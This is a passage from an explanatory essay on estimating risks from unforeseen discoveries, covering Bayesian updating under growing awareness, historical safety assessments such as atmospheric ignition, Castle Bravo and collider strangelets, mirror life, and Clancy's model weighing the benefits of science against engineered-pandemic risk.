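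One test concerned the creation of matter from light. According to standard theory, two colliding photons can produce an electron and a positron, and physicists have checked the predicted rate in three very different ways. Combining the results in the usual way gives a 90 per cent probability that the true rate is between 2 and 11 per cent below the prediction, which would suggest an error in a fundamental theory. However, the three results disagree with one another by more than their stated margins allow. Press's method takes this into account and gives a range from about a quarter of the predicted rate to nearly five times that rate. The second method gives a range from 0.4 to 2.5 times the predicted rate. Both ranges include the prediction, so neither is evidence against the theory.

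In his three physics tests, Hatfield found that the central margin of uncertainty usually roughly doubled. The probability of extreme results rose by many orders of magnitude, and the two methods' estimates of that probability usually agreed to within a factor of about ten.

The fusion example shows where the extra probability comes from. For illustration, Hatfield assumed an estimate that ignition needs 10 megajoules, give or take 1, and a prior spread evenly in log space between 2 and 100. If the estimate is sound, there is practically no chance that ignition needs more than 50 megajoules. If the estimate is worthless, only the prior applies, and the probability is ln 2 / ln 50, or about 17.7 per cent. With a 20 per cent chance that the estimate is worthless, the overall probability is 0.2 × 17.7, or about 3.5 per cent.

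| Method | 90 per cent range for the energy needed |
|---|---|
| Usual calculation | 9 to 12 megajoules |
| Press | 7 to 33 megajoules |
| Bernal and colleagues | 4 to 73 megajoules |

In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility achieved ignition with about 2 megajoules of laser energy, which is outside all three ranges. This shows that even a very wide range can miss the answer. It doesn't refute either method, because Hatfield chose the 10-megajoule estimate only as an illustration.

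Both methods also need a quantity to measure and a prior range for it, and they work best with several independent measurements. Hatfield acknowledges that they could not account for some surprises. For instance, astronomers estimate the mass of the dark matter around galaxies, but if dark matter does not exist, those estimates are meaningless, and adjusting the margins of error would not fix them. The danger of an unconceived invention is more like this case, because nobody knows what to measure.

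### The catch-all hypothesis

Credences in a complete list of possibilities have to add up to 100 per cent. Since nobody can list possibilities they have not thought of, a Bayesian may add a last entry, "something else", which philosophers call the catch-all hypothesis. The credences can then add up, but Bayes' theorem also requires the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, which is hard to assign for "something else".

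*The worldview of David Deutsch* quotes Deutsch's example of the theory that nuclear fusion powers the sun. The theory's negation, that fusion does not power the sun, explains nothing. Physicists can calculate from the fusion theory how many neutrinos, a type of particle, should reach the Earth. They cannot calculate this from the negation, because the number depends on what powers the sun instead.

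The same difficulty affects safety tests. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a new technology carries a catastrophic danger of a kind nobody has thought of, and a small trial then goes well. If 99 per cent of such dangers would have appeared in the trial, the probability should fall to about 0.01 per cent. If they appear only after worldwide use, the trial would have gone well anyway, and the probability should stay at 1 per cent. The regulator cannot choose between these figures without knowing something about the danger.

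Scientists can often ignore the catch-all by comparing only the theories they have. If the evidence is ten times as probable under one theory as under another, the odds shift by a factor of ten in favor of the first, however probable the catch-all is. This method doesn't help with undiscovered dangers, because they all fall within the catch-all.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists should take the catch-all seriously. He examined nineteenth-century theories of heredity, among other cases, and found that leading scientists repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that fitted their evidence equally well and were later accepted. He called this the problem of unconceived alternatives. *The Unknowable Future* cites the physicist Albert Michelson, who declared in 1894 that physicists had already discovered the more important fundamental laws. Relativity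 and quantum mechanics followed within a few decades.

Stanford criticizes reasoning by elimination, in which scientists accept a theory because they have ruled out its rivals. This works only if they have thought of all the serious rivals. A safety review that rules out every danger on its list has the same weakness. But Stanford's cases are about how often the truth was in the catch-all. To find out how often a disaster was there, a historian would have to collect different cases.

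Walker raised with Deutsch a related distinction from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a "small world", people can consider every possible outcome before they act, while in a "large world" they have to deal with some outcomes only as they arise. Walker reported that Savage thought Bayesian decision theory made sense only in small worlds. Several economists and philosophers have since tried to work out what a Bayesian should do when something happens that they hadn't considered.

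### When a new possibility turns up

The usual Bayesian rule is conservative. Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* summarizes it roughly as holding fixed any credences that the new experience does not directly affect. This gives a precise answer when someone learns that a possibility they had already considered is true, but no answer when they think of a completely new possibility, because they have no prior credence in it to update, as Roussos (2024) explains in *Awareness revision and belief extension*.

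The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this in 2013, called reverse Bayesianism. A person who becomes aware of a new possibility should keep the old ones in the same proportions. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) states the condition for any two events E and F that the person already had in mind:

P_new(E) / P_new(F) = P_old(E) / P_old(F)

Suppose the forecaster in 1900 considered three candidates for the main source of energy in 2000, and then heard about nuclear power. The table shows the revised credences if the forecaster gives nuclear power 20 per cent or 1 per cent.

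| Main source in 2000 | Before | Nuclear at 20% | Nuclear at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 60% | 48% | 59.4% |
| Oil | 30% | 24% | 29.7% |
| Water power | 10% | 8% | 9.9% |
| Nuclear power | not considered | 20% | 1% |

Coal is twice as likely as oil in every column. Ruling out nuclear power again would return the forecaster to the original credences, so in this sense the rule reverses Bayesian updating.

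Both revised columns satisfy the rule, so it doesn't determine how much credence the new possibility should get. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) describes this as a key feature of the model and adds a further assumption to narrow down the answer. For someone who has just thought of a possible black ball, the credence given to the new possibility is the number that matters most. In its original form, the rule also applies only once somebody has thought of the danger. Karni and Vierø later extended it to people who expect that they may become aware of something new.

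Steele and Stefánsson object that a new possibility can also change the relative probabilities of the old ones. In one example, someone sees their partner, who had claimed to be working late, enter a close friend's house, and suspects an affair. Another acquaintance suggests that the two may be planning a surprise birthday party. This new possibility should make an affair less likely relative to an innocent friendship. In the energy example, reactors could replace coal in power stations more easily than petrol in cars, so the forecaster might reasonably take most of the 20 points from coal, leaving coal at 42 per cent and oil at 29.

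In an abstract for a Stockholm University seminar, Stefánsson called the rule "not generally fitting" and said that he and Steele defend a more restricted principle instead. Even the older maxim about unaffected credences would preserve the ratio of coal to oil only if nuclear power had no bearing on it.

Counterexamples by the philosopher Anna Mahtani, which Roussos discusses, raise another problem. In a case of this type, the forecaster in 1900 also has a credence in "the main source burns no fuel". Water power is the only such source on the list, so both have a credence of 10 per cent, and coal is six times as likely as either. Nuclear power also burns nothing, so if coal has to stay six times as likely as water power and also six times as likely as a source that burns no fuel, nuclear power must get a credence of zero. Roussos suggests first working out how the new idea changes the possibilities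 people already had in mind, and only then assigning credences to the enlarged set.

Later models relax the rule in other ways. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to rule out something a person had thought possible. Halpern and Piermont (2020), in *Dynamic Awareness*, model people who can reason about their own lack of awareness, and note that telling someone about a possibility may also give them information. A patient whose doctor mentions an unfamiliar disease learns that it exists, and may also infer that the doctor has a reason to mention it.

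In an October 2025 note, Schipper shows that a slight doubt about one's own credences can break the pattern. Suppose a forecaster finds two sets of odds almost equally plausible. The first makes coal twice as likely as oil, and the second reverses those odds. The forecaster uses the first because it seems slightly better. If the idea of nuclear power then makes the second seem better, the forecaster switches to it, and the odds between coal and oil reverse even though the proportions within each set haven't changed. Schipper thinks this may better describe how people respond to transformative ideas.

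Economists have also begun to use reverse Bayesianism in applied work. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) uses it in a model of contracts, where the person offering the contract may be unaware of some types of people who could accept it. The economist who builds the model can compare the full list of types with the shorter list that person has in mind. Nobody has a full list of possible technologies, so nobody can check in this way how much a forecaster has missed.

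### A range instead of a number

People who find any single number arbitrary can use an imprecise credence, which is a range of probabilities. They might say only that the chance of a catastrophe is between 1 in a million and 1 in 100. A range avoids false precision, but it may not lead to a decision.

The line of research described earlier, with a likely benefit of 1 unit and a possible loss of 2,000, has a positive expected value if the chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 2,001. At 1 in a million, the expected value is about +1, and at 1 in 100 it is about −19. The range includes both probabilities, so we can't use expected value to decide whether the research should go ahead.

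The person needs a further rule to decide. Under a cautious rule, they judge the research by the worst probability in the range and reject it. A more permissive rule allows any choice that is best according to at least one probability in the range, so they may either go ahead or stop.

The permissive rule can let someone pass up a guaranteed profit, as the philosopher Adam Elga pointed out in 2010. Suppose a person's credence in an event ranges from 10 to 80 per cent. A first bet loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it does not. A second bet, offered immediately afterwards, wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it does not. Accepting both guarantees a profit of $5, but each bet has an expected loss at some probability in the range, so the rule allows the person to refuse both. Defenders of imprecise credences can answer that a sensible person would plan for the two bets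 together. That is easy when the bets come in quick succession, but harder with decisions about research, which different people make decades apart.

A range leaves the decision open only if it includes the break-even point. If the upper end of the range were 1 in 10,000, the expected value of the research would be at least +0.8, and both rules would allow it. The dispute would then be about what could justify lowering the upper end from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. Tests and accident records might justify that for a known chemical or a familiar type of reactor. For a danger nobody has described, the person would first need some clue about what kind of danger it could be.

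## Can a dangerous idea be recognised before it is pursued?

A laboratory or government usually has to decide about one line of research rather than judge the urn as a whole. It may know a good deal about that line even if nobody knows how many black balls remain.

Szilard's chain reaction is a mixed example of recognising a dangerous idea early. Szilard saw the danger years before anyone could make the weapon, though Rutherford had missed it. Szilard later tried to persuade other physicists not to publish work that led towards a bomb, but he and Einstein also wrote to warn President Roosevelt. Their warning helped to start the project that built the bomb, which, as Bostrom recounts, the American government pursued as quickly as it could after some further prompting from the British.

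### Would a nuclear explosion ignite the atmosphere?

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes two ways this might have happened. In the heat of the explosion, nitrogen nuclei in the air could fuse with one another or with hydrogen from water vapour. If the energy released heated the surrounding air enough, the reaction would spread.

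Robert Oppenheimer, later the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train east to discuss the problem with the physicist Arthur Compton, and they concluded that it needed more work. Compton thought it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity, according to a remark quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, was much less worried. "I didn't believe it from the first minute," he said in a 1982 interview quoted by Nautilus, and he recalled finding unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse before the first bomb exploded in July 1945.

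Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the case for safety in a classified report the following year. A fire spreads only if it produces energy faster than it loses it. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, they release fast particles that heat the nuclei around them. Some of this heat passes to electrons, which give it off as X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so most of their energy escapes instead of heating the next layer of air.

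The three physicists lacked measurements, so they used assumptions that exaggerated the danger. In one version, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei fused practically every time they met. Even so, the energy losses always exceeded the gains. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, fell as the temperature rose. It was still about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees, far above the few million degrees to which a nuclear explosion heats the air.

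They had reservations about this conclusion, as the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent notes in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003). They allowed a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way than they had analysed. They also called further work highly desirable, because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis.

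In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure these reactions. Alexander Zucker, one of the young physicists who ran it, recalled that for security reasons nobody told them directly why the results mattered. Nitrogen nuclei turned out to fuse less readily than was assumed in the report, so the margin of safety was larger than first thought.

Their conclusion was correct, but they had not considered another reaction involving nitrogen. Wiescher and Langanke point out that neutrons from the explosions turned some of the nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. By the 1960s, nuclear tests had doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere. This reaction could not have ignited the air, so leaving it out did not affect their conclusion, but the omission shows that a careful study of one danger can miss a worldwide effect of the same explosions.

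The case also produced a famous probability with no known basis. In a 1959 magazine article, the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton had been prepared to stop the test if the chance of global catastrophe was greater than three in a million, and that calculations had put it slightly lower. With a world population of about 2.3 billion, a three-in-a-million chance meant an expected loss of about 7,000 lives. Kent found nothing in the 1946 report that could yield such a figure. When he asked Bethe about it in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and said it was far too large. The physicists had a strong argument that ignition was impossible, but no measure of how likely that argument was to be wrong.

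### Castle Bravo

The Castle Bravo test took place on 1 March 1954 at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The hydrogen bomb was expected to yield 6 megatons but yielded 15, making it roughly 1,000 times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The lithium isotope the designers were counting on made up only 40 per cent of the lithium in the fuel, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses the test as an example of a failed model. The designers understood the underlying physics, but their list of reactions was incomplete. They were experts in a hard science and knew that a mistake could do great harm, so carelessness is not an obvious explanation.

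The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's official history, *CASTLE BRAVO* (2013), complicates this story. Eleven days before the test, the designers sent the task force an upper limit for the yield, "which is not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations". The agency reports that the designers and the task force's scientists thought the yield could be as high as 15 megatons. The task force used the maximum yield to plan how to protect people and the most likely yield to plan how to protect equipment. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, had already set a minimum distance for aircraft based on his own upper limit, which was above 15 megatons. The agency thinks this may have prevented immediate deaths.

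The agency belongs to the Defense Department and relies mainly on the task force's own records, so it is hardly neutral. But the message about the upper limit dates from before the test, so it is not an excuse made up afterwards. It also fits the view of Ord and colleagues. The designers' best estimate was badly wrong, and people who distrusted it had left a margin for error.

They had left no such margin for the fallout. It overexposed about 665 islanders to radiation, and a fisherman on a Japanese boat died. The unexpected yield worsened the contamination, but the agency argues that the inhabited atolls would have been contaminated anyway. A 7-megaton test later in the series sent up a cloud nearly as large as Bravo's. The forecasters' real mistake was to give too little weight to debris from the stratosphere. Fine dust can stay at that height for months, but Bravo exploded on a coral reef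 and threw up larger particles, which fell on the atolls within hours.

Earlier tests had encouraged this mistake. Before a large test in 1952, officials had worried about fallout far from the site, and afterwards their fears looked unrealistic. This and budget cuts led planners to try to avoid evacuating islanders in 1954. Some months before Bravo, scientists also scaled up the fallout pattern from a 1.1-kiloton explosion in Nevada, although Bravo was nearly 14,000 times as powerful. Their map showed the inhabited atolls far outside the hazardous area.

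### What the Moon's survival rules out

Another safety argument used evidence from nature. In 1999 some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), then about to open at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, might create a strangelet, a lump of the strange matter in Bostrom's Type-0 example. Kent lists five conditions that would all have to hold for a strangelet to destroy the Earth. Strange matter would have to be stable and form negatively charged lumps, and the collider would have to produce them. A lump would then have to survive being slowed down by ordinary matter and grow by absorbing nuclei. Physicists generally found the theoretical arguments against the first three conditions convincing.

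Two groups of physicists also looked for evidence that depended less on theory. Cosmic rays have been striking the Moon for 4.5 billion years, in collisions similar to those planned at RHIC, without destroying it. From this, Busza and colleagues derived upper bounds on the risk over the collider's planned ten years. In their revised paper, these ranged from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on how cautious their assumptions were. Dar and colleagues used the observed rate of exploding stars to derive a main bound of 2 in 100 million.

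In a critique first circulated in 2000, Kent did not dispute the theoretical arguments, but he thought the bounds were far too weak to be reassuring by themselves. With six billion people at risk, a chance of 1 in 100,000 means an expected loss of 60,000 lives, and a chance of 2 in 100 million means an expected loss of 120. Kent doubted that any government would approve a collider that was certain to kill 120 people. He also cited a British rule for nuclear waste, which tolerates at most a one in a million chance per year of killing about five people. The world's population was about a billion times larger than that group, so he reasoned that a consistent limit on the risk of killing everyone would be around 1 in 10¹⁵ per year.

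Alvaro de Rujula, a member of the second group, called it "absurd" to multiply a bound by the world's population. His objection was fair if the product was meant as a forecast, because a bound is not an estimate. Kent agreed that the true risk could well be zero, and said it was zero if current theory was correct. His test was whether people would go ahead if they knew the risk was as high as the bound.

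In a note added in 2015, Kent explained how little the Moon's survival rules out. The bounds correspond to a rate at which cosmic rays would have made, on average, one dangerous strangelet on the Moon over its lifetime. At that rate, the chance of making none is e⁻¹, or about 37 per cent. The table extends this calculation to other levels of risk, using the most cautious of the revised bounds.

| Risk of catastrophe in ten years of RHIC | Dangerous strangelets expected on the Moon so far | Chance that the Moon would have survived |
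|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 33,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | Less than 1 in 10⁴³ |

The Moon's survival practically rules out a risk of 1 in 1,000. It is weak evidence against a risk of 1 in 100,000 and almost no evidence against a risk of 1 in a million, which would still mean an expected loss of 6,000 lives.

Both groups had at first made much stronger claims. Busza and colleagues described bounds of about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", but removed that description after Kent objected. Dar and colleagues wrote that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. If the risk were as high as their bound allowed, running it for that long would have a 63 per cent chance of destroying the Earth. Kent understood that the American government had approved the experiment partly because of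 the original claims. As far as he knew, Brookhaven never sought approval again based on the revised paper.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that its own reasoning is sound. Ord and colleagues offer a formula for taking the other possibility into account. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. If X happens, the argument is either sound or unsound, so the probabilities of these two cases add up to the total:

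P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. The formula therefore becomes

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The report provides only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The total is

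10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

This is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so lowering the report's estimate from one in a billion to one in a trillion would make almost no difference.

There is some evidence on how often arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Another study found errors in about 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, though most were rounding or copying errors. The analysis by Dar and colleagues had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3 per cent, far greater than the risk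 the analysis was meant to exclude.

Ord and colleagues suggest looking for flaws in three places. The calculation may be wrong, as when a Mars spacecraft was lost in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric. The model may leave something out, as at Castle Bravo. Or the theory may be inadequate. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's loss of heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, when nobody knew that radioactivity was heating it from within. A second team can catch an arithmetic mistake by repeating the work, but Kelvin could not have discovered radioactivity by rechecking his calculation.

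The remaining input, the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, is much harder to estimate. Error rates are little help, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. Ord and colleagues concede that "we really have very little idea" what value to use for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). In the example above, the answer depends almost entirely on this guess.

| Guessed risk if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
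|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10,000 |

Readers can therefore use the formula to tell that a figure of one in a billion can't be taken at face value, but not to work out what the figure should be. Ord and colleagues also allow for the possibility that their own paper is wrong. Even if there were a 90 per cent chance that it was, and that reports should be taken at face value, the total risk in the example would be about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the stated risk.

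Critics might object that the formula could forbid anything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues answer that nobody knows of any way a pencil could destroy the world, so it seems just as likely that *not* dropping it would do so, and the two risks cancel. For a collider, physicists had at least described a mechanism. This answer relies heavily on having a described mechanism, which is missing for a danger that nobody has thought of.

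A second argument for safety can reduce the danger of relying on the first. If each argument has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. If we keep the guess of a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster when the arguments are flawed, the risk from flaws falls from 1 in a million to 1 in a billion. In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano combined several arguments that black holes made at the LHC would be safe. They argued that such black holes would evaporate at once. If they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made similar ones that got trapped in the Earth. If the black holes were both stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

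The same mistaken theory could undermine more than one of these arguments, so they are not completely independent. Kent made this point about RHIC, where the physicists needed theory to calculate what should have happened on the Moon.

Experts can also disagree about whether an argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues consider the RHIC safety case flawed because it ignored observation selection effects, an omission Tegmark and Bostrom later corrected. If Thomas is right about survival, ignoring those effects was not a flaw.

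### Mirror life

Scientists described the danger of mirror life before anyone could make it, whereas the bombs and colliders were already being built or planned when physicists studied their dangers. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. All known life uses the same form of each main building block, and a mirror bacterium would be made from the opposite forms.

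In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria could be extraordinarily dangerous. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shapes of their molecules, and might not respond properly to the reversed molecules of mirror bacteria. The natural enemies that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack them either. Mirror bacteria could then infect people, animals and plants and spread through the environment. Some of the group had hoped to make mirror cells. The scientists recommended that nobody try to create mirror bacteria, and that funders refuse to support the work, unless compelling evidence showed that it would be safe.

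Some researchers objected that mirror bacteria were too remote a prospect to justify restrictions, which might hold back useful chemistry. Mirror molecules break down slowly in the body, so they could make long-lasting medicines. The warning was not meant to stop research on the molecules themselves. Another objection was that a mirror bacterium might starve, since much of the food in nature would have the wrong form for it. The scientists who issued the warning replied that it might live on nutrients that are the same in both forms.

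Much of the later discussion, including at conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025, was about where research should stop. Banning only the finished organism would allow every step that leads to it, but banning the early steps would also stop harmless work. In 2024 the authors thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away. If they were right, both sides in late 2026 must still rely on general biology and on experiments with separate molecules. The most direct test of the danger would be to make the organism, which the warning is meant to prevent.

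Mirror life gives some hope that black balls can be recognised early. The scientists saw the problem without a design for the organism, because it followed from a well-known fact about how living things recognise molecules. But foresight should not be judged only by such cases, because reports and conferences cover the dangers that somebody noticed in time and leave out those that everyone has missed so far.

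### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a difficulty in controlling technology. While a technology is new, people can easily change or stop it, but they do not know enough about its effects to see why they should. By the time the harm is clear, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive.

Manufacturers introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) around 1930 as safe replacements for refrigerants that were poisonous or flammable. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. By then refrigerators, spray cans and many other products used them. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in 1987. Controlling them so late was difficult, but it was possible partly because the damage built up over decades. Governments could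 not wait for clear evidence if a technology could devastate civilization soon after it appeared.

Evidence that an idea may be a black ball has to come before anyone pursues it. Physicists could study on paper whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, because they could state exactly what would have to happen. No one in 1930 was asking what CFCs would do to the upper atmosphere, so even a careful safety review would probably have approved them.

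### Slowing some technologies and speeding up others

Differential technological development is a proposed way to avoid the dilemma by delaying only the dangerous technologies until protection is ready. For example, Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could supply DNA to laboratories, so that not everyone can buy a machine to make it. The policy depends on people finding clues to a technology's danger before it is discovered, which Bostrom represents in his amended urn as the textures of the balls.

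Tabarrok accepts that there are some clues to what a technology will do, such as those about its immediate uses, but thinks they don't extend much further. If a nuclear war killed billions of people, he argues, quantum mechanics would have been a black ball, yet nobody could have predicted this when physicists were developing it. The history of the ignition problem supports his argument. The method that Teller and his colleagues used to calculate reaction rates came from work on how stars burn that Teller and George Gamow had published in 1938. No reviewer of that work would have seen that it could help physicists design hydrogen bombs or show that the bombs would not ignite the atmosphere.

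His example is a weaker objection to judging each step as it comes. Quantum mechanics alone didn't give anyone a bomb, and nobody in the 1920s had to decide whether to allow one. A reviewer who waited for the discovery of fission in 1938 would have had a much clearer warning than Szilard had in 1933, but also much less time before the first bomb. The example shows that nobody can sort basic science by its distant consequences, but not that the later steps are equally hard to judge.

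Even at those later steps, the same work may be both dangerous and protective. The Oak Ridge programme that confirmed the atmosphere would not burn also measured reactions that Teller wanted to use in the hydrogen bomb. Tabarrok notes that cheaper ways to manufacture vaccines might also make it easier to produce pathogens. He adds that restrictions may stop the wrong people. Enriching uranium with lasers could serve power stations as well as weapons. An international ban would probably stop the companies that build power stations, while governments that want weapons might ignore it.

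A simple calculation shows how much the probability of catastrophe depends on the quality of the clues. Suppose there is one dangerous technology and one antidote, each equally likely to arrive first without any review, and that catastrophe follows if the dangerous technology arrives first. Reviewers permanently stop the dangerous technology with probability c, but they also stop the antidote by mistake with probability f. Catastrophe then happens if the dangerous technology gets past them and the antidote is either stopped or late, which has probability (1 − c)(1 + f)/2.

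| Chance of stopping the danger | Chance of stopping the antidote | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No review | No review | 50% |
| 90% | 5% | 5% |
| 50% | 50% | 38% |
| 10% | 50% | 68% |

With good clues, the policy works very well. In the third row the clues are useless, and the risk falls only because the reviewers stop half of all research, along with its benefits. The last row is close to the outcome Tabarrok fears, in which law-abiding researchers stop and dangerous ones carry on. If reviewers stop half the antidotes, they have to stop more than a third of the dangers just to avoid making things worse.

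Tabarrok objects to letting a government decide which work is too dangerous, because a mistaken ban could last for decades and stop everyone who might have found an antidote. He does not object when scientists avoid work that seems obviously dangerous to them, or when charities encourage people to work on protection. Individual scientists make mistakes too, but others can carry on the work they wrongly abandon. This helps if the work would have led to an antidote, but it also means that others can pursue a black ball after one scientist has rightly abandoned it.

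## What happens when the risk of future discoveries is estimated in numbers?

A government or charity that funds science has to decide how much to spend, even if nobody can tell what the research will lead to. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), Matt Clancy, then a research fellow at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, tried to measure the benefits and dangers of science in the same units. He asked whether the world would be better off if science stopped for one year and then carried on as before.

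The danger in his model is a "time of perils" that begins when individuals or small groups become able to engineer viruses deadlier than any in nature. It resembles Bostrom's Type-1 vulnerability. A year's pause would delay the start of this period by a year, but it would also hold back medicine and economic growth.

### What a year of science is worth

Clancy introduces the trade-off with a parent who knows that the time of perils, when everyone has an extra chance d of dying each year, will begin when their child is born. The parent can delay this period by a year by pausing science for a year. If the child dies, the grandchild will never be born, so if each life is worth U, the expected loss from not pausing is 2dU.

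The benefits arrive late, so only the grandchild receives them. Higher income improves the grandchild's life by a share x, and better health by a share y. The parent should let science continue if

2dU < (x + y)U

The break-even risk is therefore (x + y)/2. Clancy estimates that a year of science raises all later incomes by 0.25 per cent. He assumes that well-being rises with the logarithm of income and that a year of healthy life is worth 2 on this scale, so x is 0.0025/2, or 0.125 per cent. He also credits science with about 56 per cent of the rise in life expectancy, which makes y about 0.26 per cent. The break-even risk is then about 0.19 per cent a year.

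His full model adds up the well-being of everyone on Earth, now and in the future, with and without the pause. He estimates that discoveries take about 20 years to become technologies in the leading countries and another 54 to reach the average person, so the benefits of today's research start after 74 years. The time of perils starts after only 15 years, and an engineered virus could spread around the world in weeks.

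He also assumes a 2 per cent chance each year that something like advanced AI or a nuclear war will change the world so much that past trends are no longer a guide. The chance that those trends still hold after 74 years is 0.98⁷⁴, or 22 per cent, so this assumption favours the pause.

The table shows the good done by the average dollar spent on science as a multiple of the good done by giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. The figures are based on forecasts from experts on biological risk and from "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts.

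| Forecasts used | Extra risk of death per year | Return, simple health model | Return, more realistic health model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time of perils | 0 | 331 | 69 |
| Superforecasters | 0.0021% | 326 | 68 |
| Experts | 0.0385% | 239 | 48 |

In the simple version, a pause slows population growth permanently. In the more realistic version, which Clancy prefers, the number of births stays the same and medical progress gradually slows. This makes the returns much smaller, but the break-even risk falls only from 0.15 to 0.13 per cent a year. In a population of eight billion, 0.13 per cent is more than 10 million extra deaths a year. The experts' forecasts imply about 3 million, and the superforecasters' about 170,000.

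Changing the other assumptions makes little difference to this result. If the time of perils would otherwise begin next year, the break-even risk in the simple version falls to 0.13 per cent. If better science also makes the danger slightly less severe, the break-even risk rises to 0.18 per cent. If scientists have already published the dangerous discoveries, a pause would lose the benefits without delaying the danger.

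### How extinction changes the answer

Those calculations leave out disasters that end civilization. If a virus killed everyone, humanity would also lose whatever follows the present era. Clancy values that future at λ years of the present well-being of everyone on Earth. If the yearly risk of extinction during the time of perils is dₓ, the expected loss from bringing the danger forward by a year is very nearly dₓ × λ such years.

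With the superforecasters' figures, the realistic version of the model implies that a year of science is worth about 0.03 years of the world's present well-being, or 11 days. Their forecasts imply an extinction risk of about 1 in 625,000 a year, so science breaks even when λ is about 0.03 × 625,000, or 19,000 years. With the experts' figures, a year of science is worth about 8 days and the extinction risk is 1 in 4,375 a year, so science breaks even when λ is 95 years. In the simple version, the break-even values are 91,000 years with the superforecasters' figures and 472 years with the experts'.

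Suppose someone expects the population to stay constant and income to grow by 1 per cent a year, and discounts the future by 0.2 per cent a year. That future is worth about 1,750 years of present well-being by Clancy's formula. Under every version of the model, this person should support science if the superforecasters are right and a pause if the experts are right.

Clancy estimates a 3 in 4 chance that the superforecasters are right and a 1 in 4 chance that the experts are. If the experts are right, he gives a 50 per cent chance each to two further possibilities: that the dangerous discoveries have yet to be made, and that faster science would not bring protection sooner. Multiplying the three probabilities (0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5) gives about a 6 per cent chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk. He recognises that a large enough loss in those cases could outweigh the gains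 in all the others, but he declines to calculate an overall answer because he distrusts models that go so far beyond historical experience.

### The tournament behind the figures

The forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. They made forecasts alone, debated them within their own group and then joined mixed teams. The organisers offered money for accurate forecasts and for persuading others.

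The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the main results, and Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives those for engineered pathogens. In the table, "catastrophe" means an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and "extinction" means that fewer than 5,000 people remain. The last three rows compare the superforecasters only with experts on biological risk.

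| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of people | 4% | 10.25% |
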